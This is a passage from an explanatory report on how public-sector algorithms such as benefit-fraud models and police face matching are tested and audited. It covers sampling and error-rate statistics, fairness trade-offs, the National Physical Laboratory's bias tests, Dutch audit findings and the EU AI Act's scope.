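Adding a few other investigations does not help much. If staff also investigated 500 unflagged claims after tip-offs and found 100 of them wrong, the model would appear to have caught 960 of the 1,060 wrong claims found, or 91%. That figure would still be unreliable, because claims that attract tip-offs are not typical of those nobody checks.

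A random sample corrects this because every claim, flagged or not, has the same chance of selection. Out of 1,000 claims picked at random from group A, about 20 would be wrong, and the model would have flagged about 12 of those, which gives the correct share of 60%. The tester can include extra flagged claims to save money if the calculation gives them less weight.

Someone still has to check each sampled claim. The checkers should not know which claims the model flagged, or they may look harder at those. They will also make mistakes, so it is worth having two people check some of the same claims to see how often they disagree.

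Random checks cost money and also burden the people checked. Most of them have done nothing to attract suspicion, but they still have to find documents and answer questions. That is a reason to keep the sample as small as the question allows and not to stop anyone's payments during the check.

### Measuring the errors

Three measures do most of the work:

- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags.
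- The share caught is the share of wrong claims that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.

In the example, the model catches 60% of wrong claims in both groups, but it flags 3% of correct claims in group A and 6% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong claims | 1,600 | 400 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 960 | 240 |
| Correct claims | 78,400 | 19,600 |
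| Correct claims flagged | 2,352 | 1,176 |
| All flags | 3,312 | 1,416 |
| Share caught | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 6% |
| Precision | 29% | 17% |

Precision is about 29% in group A (960 of 3,312 flags) and about 17% in group B (240 of 1,416). Most flags are therefore wrong in both groups, and in group B about five in six are wrong. Group B makes a fifth of the claims but receives a third of the false flags.

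A department could truthfully announce that this model catches the same share of wrong claims in each group, and that it classifies 96% of claims correctly in group A and 93% in group B. But overall accuracy is close to useless when the thing being looked for is rare. Because 98% of claims are correct, a model that never flagged anyone would classify 98% of claims correctly.

The tester sees only a sample, so some gaps will appear by chance. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist (95% confidence) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). With those settings, the number of correct claims needed in each group is roughly

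n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 745.

The 1.96 comes from the confidence level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary from sample to sample, and the last one is the square of the gap. Because the gap is squared, detecting a small gap takes a very large sample. To tell 3% from 4%, the tester would need about 5,300 correct claims per group.

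About 760 random claims from each group would contain the necessary 745 correct ones but only about 15 wrong ones, so an estimate of the share of wrong claims caught would have a margin of about 25 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 92 wrong claims, and so about 4,600 random claims, per group. To get enough claims, a small council with a few hundred cases a year would have to pool several years or share a test with other councils that use the same tool.

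### Why groups cannot match on every measure

The measures are tied together by the base rate, which is the share of claims that are wrong. Take any group. The wrong claims flagged are the base rate times the share caught. For every right flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision false ones. Multiplying these gives the false flags, and dividing by the share of claims that are correct gives the false positive rate:

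false positive rate = share caught × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision].

For group A that is 0.6 × 0.0204 × 2.45, which comes to 0.03, as it should.

Suppose 4% of claims are wrong in a third group, C. If the model catches 60% of them and has a false positive rate of 3%, exactly as in group A, its precision is about 45% in group C, against 29% in A. If the department adjusts the model so that precision is 29% in both groups and it still catches 60% of wrong claims, the false positive rate in group C must rise to about 6%. People in group C with correct claims are then about twice as likely as those in group A to face a pointless check. No adjustment makes all three measures equal across the two groups, unless the model flags no correct claims or catches no wrong ones.

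The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), during the dispute over ProPublica's finding that the reoffending score had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The company that sold the score replied, also correctly, that its precision was about the same for both races. About half of the Black defendants and two-fifths of the white defendants in the data had reoffended, so a score with equal precision was almost certain to have unequal false positive rates.

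Somebody therefore has to decide which measure matters most for a given use. If a flag holds up an honest person's money, the false positive rate seems the best choice, because it is the chance that an honest person is flagged. An official deciding how far to trust a flag needs to know the precision.

In the original example, base rates are equal in groups A and B, so the identity does not make any gap unavoidable. The model is worse at recognising correct claims from group B. When a department argues that fraud is more common in one group, as DWP has, the tester should ask how it knows. If the figure comes from past investigations, it partly reflects which claims staff chose to investigate.

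### Testing the staff

People who defend a model that raises many false flags usually say that a person reviews each one. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023), which records an expert workshop, lists human inspection among the things an evaluation should consider, along with the data and the algorithm.

One way to test reviewers is to give two groups of staff the same claims, for which the tester knows the true answers, and show the model's flag to only one group. If the staff who see the flag refuse more correct claims, the flag is swaying them. The tester can also slip known cases into the ordinary workload to see how staff behave when they are busy, not just in an exercise.

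Even careful and impartial reviewers do not remove a gap between groups. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 5% of the correct claims that the model sends them, whichever group the claimant belongs to. They would refuse about 118 people in group A and 59 in group B, but someone with a correct claim would still be twice as likely to be wrongly refused in group B as in group A.

### Reporting

A useful report gives the counts behind each percentage, the margins of error, and the version and threshold tested. It also states what the tester did not examine and which changes to the model or threshold would call for a new test. The owner should be able to correct factual mistakes and publish a reply, but not rewrite the findings.

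### The National Physical Laboratory's tests of police face matching

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has tested several of the face-matching systems that British police use or plan to use. Its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) examined NEC's NeoFace software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, mainly in live use, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist.

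Nobody knows the identity of everyone in a street crowd, so testers have no true outcomes to compare the software's matches with. NPL got round this by recruiting 405 people, most of them from agencies that supply film extras, plus some police cadets. It photographed them and sent them past the cameras during five real police operations in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Each wore a barcoded badge, which staff scanned after every walk. NPL later replayed the video through the software using watchlists of its own. It counted an error whenever the software missed a volunteer who was on the list or matched one who was not. NPL had about 4,000 walks to analyse in each condition.

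The watchlist consisted mostly of some 178,000 custody photographs, about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. That is roughly 20 times as many as on any list the police had used. False matches are rare, but a longer list produces enough of them to count.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False positive rate | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers | White volunteers |
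|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, two-thirds of the people falsely matched were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. Almost equal numbers of men and women were falsely matched. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.6, the software's default, where he found no statistically significant imbalance. At that setting, with a more realistic watchlist of 10,000 faces, he estimated about one false alert for every 6,000 people who pass by.

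A crowd of 30,000 would then produce about five false alerts. The share of alerts that are correct, called precision, depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If there are ten, the software will recognise about nine of them and most alerts will be right, but if there is only one, most will be wrong. The study could measure the false positive rate but not the precision, because the police would need to know who was really walking past.

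The study's test of fairness is open to criticism because it is easier to pass when fewer people take part. It treated a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.6, with slightly looser settings for detecting faces, the software recognised 83% of Black women on the watchlist and 90% of everyone else. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just over the 5% limit, so the system passed. Only 60 Black women took part, and repeated walks by the same person add less evidence than they seem to, since the software will tend to confuse the same faces again.

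When Mansfield presented the results to MPs, he said the system was biased at low thresholds but that he believed the police did not use those, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Big Brother Watch (2023) objected that the study had confirmed race and sex biases and that mitigating them depended on police settings.

### The Police National Database

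The objection about settings turned out to matter for a different system. Police across the UK can search for an unknown face, perhaps from a doorbell camera, among some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make about 25,000 such searches a month. The software comes from another supplier, Cognitec, and the version in use dated from 2020, although the company had released several updates since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

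The Home Office commissioned a test of it in winter 2023. The National Physical Laboratory reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, dated October 2025 and published on 4 December 2025. The test reused photographs of 401 of the 2022 volunteers and again searched a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the person was in the database, and with no threshold the right photograph ranked first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any match was a different person. A false positive here is one of these 3,914 searches that returns anyone above the threshold.

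| Threshold | True match found | False positives: Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

(Cognitec's scores are on a different scale from NEC's, so 0.8 here does not compare with 0.6 in the earlier table.)

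At 0.8, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is uncertain because the margin of error for white people is as large as their rate, but the gap is far too big to be chance. The rate was also higher for women (3.8%) than for men (1.5%). Much of that difference came from Black women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women (5.3% against 3.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found only 87% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 91% of the white people and 98% of the Asian people.

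A false match harms someone whose custody photograph is on file and who now looks like a suspect, not the unknown person in the doorbell picture, who has escaped identification. The person harmed usually, though not always, belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police search for. NPL estimated who the false top matches would be if searches followed the pattern of arrests, using a threshold of 0.7. Black women were about 1% of the people arrested but 9% of the estimated false matches, while White men were 69% of those arrested and 29% of the estimated false matches.

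The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. Unless police narrow a search or use a stricter threshold, false positives are probably more common in real use than in the table. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV footage.

NPL chose a threshold of 0.8 for its main comparison because the variation between groups was visible there, and did not identify it as the setting that police used. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives results for "the operational setting used by police" but does not state the threshold. It reports that at this setting the software found a true match over 99% of the time and was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Leaving out the threshold is a serious omission from a report on bias,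 because NPL's table shows a true match rate of 99% or more at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the false positive rate for Black people at those thresholds ranges from 5.5% to 51%.

### What the Home Office did next

By then the Home Office had bought a new algorithm and planned operational tests for early 2026. It said the algorithm could run at settings with no significant variation between groups. In a companion report, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) examined an algorithm from the supplier Idemia, intended for a new national matching service. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate how forces use the searches. In November 2026 the Home Office promised an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

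Other public bodies were less satisfied with how the Home Office had handled the findings. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only about a week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

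Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The complaint is understandable, because a stricter threshold loses some true matches. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than 2 in every 100 true matches and cut false positives from 2.7% to 0.2%, so many of the potential suspects the police lost would have been the wrong people.

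The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and then an investigator look at every match, and that nobody acts on a match alone. NPL did not test this safeguard because its study did not cover operator checks. The inspectorate's November 2026 report gives some reason to doubt it. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence, that some acted without enough further enquiries, and that users had uploaded blurred pictures. Neither the study nor these findings give an error rate for the people and the software together, which would show how well the safeguard works.

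NPL followed international standards for testing biometric systems, and its results embarrassed its client, the Home Office, which suggests some independence. But the Home Office also provides the system, according to a minister in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), and it both commissioned the test and published the results about two years later. Another client might have insisted on testing the operators and publishing the threshold.

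### What error rates cannot show

None of these measures tests whether the model has the right target. The model in the invented example is designed to find claimants who are paid too much, so it could pass every test and still do nothing for those who are paid too little.

A commercial American health algorithm shows the damage a badly chosen target can do. Hospitals and insurers used it to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using records of about 50,000 patients at one large hospital. The algorithm scored each patient's risk by predicting what their care would cost in the following year. It predicted cost well for both Black and white patients, so a tester who took cost as the true outcome would have found little wrong.

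But the programme was meant for people who were ill, and cost understated how ill Black patients were. Less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had more trouble getting care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Black patients made up 18% of those with scores high enough for automatic selection. The figure would have been 47% if the algorithm had treated equally sick people alike.

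The researchers found this only because they had the patients' medical records as well as the scores and bills, so they could test the algorithm against a target its makers had not chosen. The hospital's algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data would not have reduced the bias. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

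Error rates also don't show whether the use is lawful. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) assessed police face matching against legal and ethical standards. One of its cases was South Wales Police's trial of live cameras, which the Court of Appeal had ruled unlawful in 2020. One reason was that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased, which a test like NPL's could have put right. Another was that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras, which would have been unlawful even if the software had never made a mistake.

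## What have outside examinations found?

The National Physical Laboratory tested face matching for the police and the Home Office. Audit offices do not need a client, because the law lets them choose what to examine and gives them access to records. The Netherlands Court of Audit has used these powers to examine algorithms since 2020. Journalists have no such powers, but in two Dutch cities they examined a model in more detail than the Court usually does.

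### The first Dutch study

For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit began by asking ministries which algorithms they used to make predictions or recommend actions, where these substantially affected government behaviour or decisions about people and businesses. The ministries reported 86, and the Court found that hardly any ministry had a complete list of its own algorithms.

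No practical standard existed for judging these algorithms, so the Court wrote one, drawing on data protection law and existing standards for IT management. Its audit framework attaches a question to each risk, under four themes:

- Governance: does anyone monitor the algorithm regularly?
- Model and data: does the model put particular groups at an unjustified disadvantage?
- Privacy: does the organisation collect more personal data than it needs?
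- IT controls: do employees lose their access when they change jobs?

Ethics has no separate list, since questions about fairness and human control run through all four.

The Court tried the framework on three algorithms: a decision tree that picks applications for extra checks, a system that detects unusual objects for inspectors, and a face recognition system that controls entry to a building. Two of the three owners could not prove that their IT controls worked, and both had handed the management of the algorithm to someone else. One owner had not kept the data, in order to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not check whether the algorithm had treated people fairly. Another owner had designed its algorithm to flag a problem with an application without giving the reason, so that staff would make their own checks.

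The Court published fairly reassuring conclusions on 26 January 2021, eleven days after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. None of the algorithms it looked at had been impossible to examine, and it found fully automatic decisions only in simple administrative tasks with no effect on private citizens. A year later, the Court described four algorithms that made partly automatic decisions with a direct effect on people or businesses, including decisions on housing benefit and state pensions. The difference may be partly one of definition, because those algorithms only approved applications and left the doubtful ones to an official. But the first study also depended on what ministries chose to report.

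### Nine algorithms

For its second study, the Court picked nine algorithms at nine organisations and named them. It chose algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses and a high chance that something was wrong, so readers cannot use the results to estimate what share of government algorithms is sound.

*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), explains how the auditors reached their verdicts. Each organisation had to show, with documents, how it limited each risk in the framework. At least two auditors then rated every safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard normally meant that a high risk remained, unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if even one high risk remained on an important point. The organisations saw the draft ratings and could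 send more evidence.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Pass | |
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Pass | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends councils signals for checking welfare payments | Pass | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores the risk of applications for Covid-19 business support | Fail | IT controls |
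| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps decide on housing benefit | Fail | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps decide on state pensions | Fail | IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Fail | No bias check or privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searches whether a foreign national is already registered | Fail | No proper agreements with the supplier |
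| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Fail | Cannot check the supplier's software |

The passport photograph case is the most worrying of the nine. The office had outsourced the algorithm under a contract with no clear terms about how it should work, and did not know which features of a photograph the algorithm used. If the software rejected people of one origin more often than others, the office would have had no way of noticing. The office and the police were also the only two organisations that had not assessed the effect on privacy.

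Six of the nine algorithms failed the audit, which sounds worse than the evidence behind it. Three of the six failed mainly because their owners could not show that only the right employees could reach the data or change the algorithm. That is a real weakness, since someone might alter the rules for state pensions without leaving a trace, but the auditors did not find that anyone had done so. They also did not find that any of the nine discriminated, though most owners had never checked for discrimination.

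A pass also proves less than it seems to. The fines algorithm passed because the agency had a service agreement with the vehicle registry and monitored performance and disruptions. The auditors relied on documents and interviews, and did not check a sample of fines to see how many had gone to the wrong person. In the UK regulators' terms, the audit was mostly a governance audit, with some inspection of the models. It could establish that the Netherlands Enterprise Agency had never analysed whether its system approved and refused the right applications, but not whether the system did so.

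### What the government changed

The state secretary for digitalisation immediately responded to the outside audit with a new round of internal checks. She asked each department's chief information officer and privacy officer whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while their owners fixed the problems. They said it was, and she accepted their assurances.

Several of the organisations examined in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) disputed the findings. The Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying because they seemed to contradict the state secretary's intentions.

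The police did have a legal point. According to a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the Court had judged their forecasting tool, the Crime Anticipation System, against general data protection law, although a separate law governs police data. That law did not require a privacy assessment when the system came into use. When the requirement was introduced later, the police concluded that it did not apply to them in this case. An auditor who applies one framework to nine organisations will sometimes apply the wrong rule, and a reluctant system owner can then dispute the rule instead of addressing the substance of the findings.

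But the objection does not address bias. The system learned from past crime data, so if police had watched some neighbourhoods more closely, it could send them back there. In another answer in the Tweede Kamer records, the minister noted that the Court could not reach a conclusion on discrimination without examining the algorithm more deeply. The minister therefore asked the police to tighten their procedures for recording bias checks, but nobody seems to have proposed that the Court or anyone else carry out that deeper examination.

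The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry still listed the system as in use in June 2024. The police later dropped it quietly, which a newspaper revealed in February 2026. In a written answer recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the minister explained that the police had started reviewing their algorithms more strictly about eighteen months earlier and found that this one no longer met current standards. Its practical benefit was also unclear, so repairing it was not worth the effort. The minister said the police had received no reports of actual discrimination, though Amnesty International had warned of the risk.

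He did not mention the 2022 audit, and the official reasons for ending the system do not include it. The audit may have contributed, and the police stopped using statistics on neighbourhood income and population in the system after 2022. But the public did not learn that the system had ended until nearly four years after the audit.

### Later examinations in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) now examines three algorithms a year in its annual audit, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (May 2026), the Court asked for improvements to the algorithm that customs officers use to select exports for checking, and rated the government's export control policy as mediocre.

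The same month, it published a more favourable report on another police system, iTrechter. Cameras read the number plates of passing cars, and iTrechter compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a car fits a profile, officers decide whether to follow it up, and they need further grounds for suspicion before they can use their powers.

The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (2026) reports that the Court checked 48 risks and that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for longer than a year. Officers and the people who build the profiles meet often and correct mistakes quickly. These safeguards are better than those the Court found around the older crime forecasts.

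The remaining gaps are still serious. The police had not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires for processing on this scale. The team in question also did not record what happened after a match, so nobody could work out how many matches officers followed up or how many of those led to anything. Without these records, the police cannot show that the system works, and outsiders cannot calculate its precision. The Algemene Rekenkamer later told MPs that the police had justified the characteristics in the profiles, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. A profile can single out an ethnic group without mentioning ethnicity if it describes behaviour that is common in that group.

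Inspectors found the clearest example of a plain mistake at the Dutch probation service, which uses a risk assessment tool in about 44,000 cases a year to help estimate whether someone will reoffend. Judges use the resulting reports in sentencing and early release decisions. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that inspectors had examined Oxrec, one of the service's algorithms, and found that the formulas for convicted people and suspects had been swapped since 2018. The algorithm also handled drug use incorrectly, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about prisoners in Sweden. It underestimated the risk in most cases.

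Finding the error required comparing the formula in the software with the correct one, not advanced statistics, yet the error stayed in place for more than seven years. A governance audit might have missed it too, because the service could have had a complete set of policies and still used the wrong formula.

### Audits of whole governments

Other audit offices have mostly examined how governments manage AI in general. Twelve of them worked together on the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) for EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions. Israel led the project, with Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. The offices chose nine topics by vote and turned them into more than 92 questions about each country's strategy, budget, rules, infrastructure, security, data, projects, staff and language technology.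 Not every office got an answer to every question.

All the countries had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Many reported productivity gains from government projects, but they did not consistently monitor the results and often measured efficiency rather than service quality or model performance. The auditors also concluded that commitments to ethics often remained general principles that nobody could test.

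The joint exercise compared national preparedness, which is useful background for a finance minister. It did not measure the error rate of any particular system, so it gives almost no help to someone whose benefit claim an algorithm has flagged.

British auditors have also worked mainly at this level. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, published in March 2024, and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. A later report on benefit fraud credited DWP with "real progress", according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. Overpayments fell from £9.7 billion to £9.5 billion in a year, but outdated computer systems and concerns about fairness were holding back the use of machine learning. The Advances model cannot have contributed much to the fall, since its direct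 savings were tiny by comparison.

The National Audit Office also scheduled a report on the department, *DWP's approach to innovation*, for autumn 2026. It deals with DWP's ambition to lead in public service innovation, raise productivity and get better value for taxpayers. A department can manage innovation well and still run a model that flags too many honest people, and checking for that requires the kind of test described in the previous section.

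Australia may soon have an audit that looks more closely at individual systems. The Australian National Audit Office is examining how Services Australia manages automated decisions at Centrelink, the benefits agency that ran Robodebt. *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making* lists three questions, one on oversight and risk management, one on how well the agency has carried out selected projects, and one on transparency and quality checks. None directly addresses whether the decisions are lawful, the question that mattered in Robodebt. In July 2026 the auditors were still gathering evidence and inviting contributions from the public.

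### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture built the first version. The model gave each person a risk score, and those with the highest scores were likely to be investigated.

Rotterdam's own audit office was the first to warn, in 2021, that the model might be using sex and place of residence to estimate risk, according to the trade magazine Compact. A member of parliament then asked about algorithms in local government, but the interior minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities are responsible for investigating their own algorithms. The city stopped using the model in 2021.

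Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* examined how Rotterdam's model had worked. The city released the model and its code under freedom of information law, and the journalists also obtained the training data, which came from 12,707 past investigations. They could therefore run the model, change one detail about a person and see how the score changed. They published the results in March 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

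The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, command of Dutch, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' impressions of their character. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score. Some inputs recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The model did little better than picking people at random.

The journalists' evidence about scores is strong because they had the actual model. Their evidence about false accusations is weaker because the training data covered only people whom the city had chosen to investigate. Rotterdam had stopped using the model before they published, so their reporting did not end its use. They did show the public which people the model flagged and why, which the city's audit office had only been able to warn about.

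### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

Amsterdam knew about these problems and tried to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications for a closer look before the city paid any money. The city used only 15 inputs and left out sex, nationality and age. It chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score, and it hired outside consultants to look for bias. It also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

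*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) is an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city let the journalists examine several versions of its welfare model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data, so personal records never left its computers.

The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Leaving out nationality had not helped, because other inputs carried some of the same information. The team then gave different weights to cases in the training data until the gap had largely disappeared, which made the model reasonably fair on paper.

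In 2023 the city tested Smart Check on real applications for three months, and the bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women now wrongly flagged more often. Smart Check also sent more applications for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those that needed investigating. The alderman responsible ended the project that November, after the city had spent about €500,000.

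The city had good reason to stop, even though the team might have adjusted the weights again. Each adjustment would have fitted the model to the latest data, with no assurance that the next group of applicants would resemble the previous one. The stronger reason was that Smart Check did not beat the caseworkers. Even a perfectly fair model would have had little purpose if it led to more investigations and found nothing extra.

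### What did the outsiders find that the owners had not?

| Examination | What the outsiders used | Main fault | Had the owner found or disclosed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Audit, nine algorithms | Documents, interviews and some inspection of the models | Missing checks on bias and staff access | Mostly not, and some owners disagreed |
| Court of Audit, iTrechter | The framework of risks and a selection of profiles | No data protection assessment or record of results | The police knew they had no assessment but kept using the system |
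| Inspectors, probation tool | The formulas and the data behind them | Formulas swapped since 2018 | No correction in more than seven years |
| Journalists, Rotterdam | Code, model and training data | Higher scores for women and people with poor Dutch | The city had a warning, but the public had not seen the pattern |
| Journalists, Amsterdam | Several versions of the model and test results | Bias that reversed in the pilot | Yes, the city found it and let the journalists in |

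Only the probation inspectors clearly found an error in an algorithm, which its owner had left in place for years. The Dutch auditors mainly found that owners did not know something they should have known. That can be just as important, since an organisation that never checks for bias will not find any, but it does not show how the algorithms affected people.

Access explains much of the difference. The journalists in Rotterdam could run the model, so they could describe how it behaved. The Court of Audit could presumably have demanded the same access, but it spread its effort over nine organisations and dozens of risks at each. If it had examined only the police system, in more depth, it might have established whether that system was biased, but it would have learned nothing about passport photographs.

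Amsterdam is the best evidence that owners sometimes admit their failures. The city tested its model, disliked the results and stopped. Unlike most of the other owners, it was still running a pilot, had not yet decided whether to adopt the model and had not budgeted for savings from it. An owner that admits the same fault after years of use also has to explain what happened to everyone the system flagged.

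Three of the nine algorithms passed, even though the Court was looking for problems, and six, including the police system, did not use nationality or similar characteristics in their calculations. The Court also warned against switching algorithms off at the first doubt. In 2019 the Social Insurance Bank tested a tool that warned councils of possible misuse of personal care budgets. The results were promising, but the minister halted it because a national version needed a change in the law. Councils had to go back to slow manual checks and received fewer warnings.

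### The limits of an audit office

The first limit is capacity. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations were using or had used. At three a year, the Court would need more than 140 years to examine them all. Many do not need examining, since 167 were still experiments. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% appeared in the public register. The Court also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk, so an auditor who relies on those classifications to choose what to examine may overlook the systems that matter most. Hiring more specialists will not be easy, as all twelve countries in the European audit reported a shortage of AI experts.

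Audit offices can also recommend changes but usually cannot compel them. The Court criticised the police in 2022 for using an algorithm without a privacy assessment, and in 2026 it found another police algorithm without one. Publicity sometimes brings change faster. In August 2023 the police told journalists at Follow the Money that they were immediately withdrawing a tool, dating from 2014, for predicting who would become violent. NL Times (2023) reported that the police had planned to check whether the tool was still valid, but dropped it because they doubted its usefulness. This spared people from a doubtful prediction, but it also means that nobody will learn how well the tool had worked in the previous nine years.

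Finally, auditors tend to examine a system after it has started making decisions. For its 2022 audit, the Court considered only algorithms in use and excluded pilots, the stage at which Amsterdam discovered its problem. The Court had also selected the tax authority's risk model from the childcare benefits scandal, but had to drop it because the authority had switched it off in July 2020.

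## Do any rules require an outside test?

Audit offices choose which algorithms to examine and will never examine most of them. Hardly any laws forbid a department to use a high-stakes algorithm until someone outside has tested it. The EU will require such tests from December 2027 at the earliest, mainly for face matching. Canada requires federal departments to consult an expert, but lets them choose the expert.

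Governments do have plenty of rules about algorithms. They impose three quite different duties:

- Under a duty to disclose, a public body must tell people that it uses an algorithm and roughly how. Nobody has to check the description.
- Under a duty to self-assess, it must examine its own algorithm and write down the result.
- Under a duty to submit to outside examination, it must let somebody else examine the algorithm, whether it wants to or not.

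A department can publish details of its algorithms and do its own assessments without an outside audit. DWP has published a transparency record and a fairness assessment of its Advances model, and it decided what to include in both.

Suppose a benefits department builds a machine learning model that scores everyone who already receives housing support. Officers review the highest-scoring claims and can cut or stop payments. Whether an outsider must examine the model depends on the country.

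### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The list also covers systems that assign students to schools, assess the risk of reoffending, help decide asylum claims or recognise faces at a distance.

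The housing model probably belongs on the list. The department can't use the Act's exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring claimants on their personal data is profiling. Its better argument is that the model was never on the list, because it chooses which claims to review and doesn't evaluate eligibility. That seems weak, since the point of the reviews is to find benefits to reduce. If a court accepted it, though, the department would have none of the duties that come with the high-risk label.

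Some harmful algorithms fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to turn inputs into outputs. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, which inferred nothing because people had written its whole rule.

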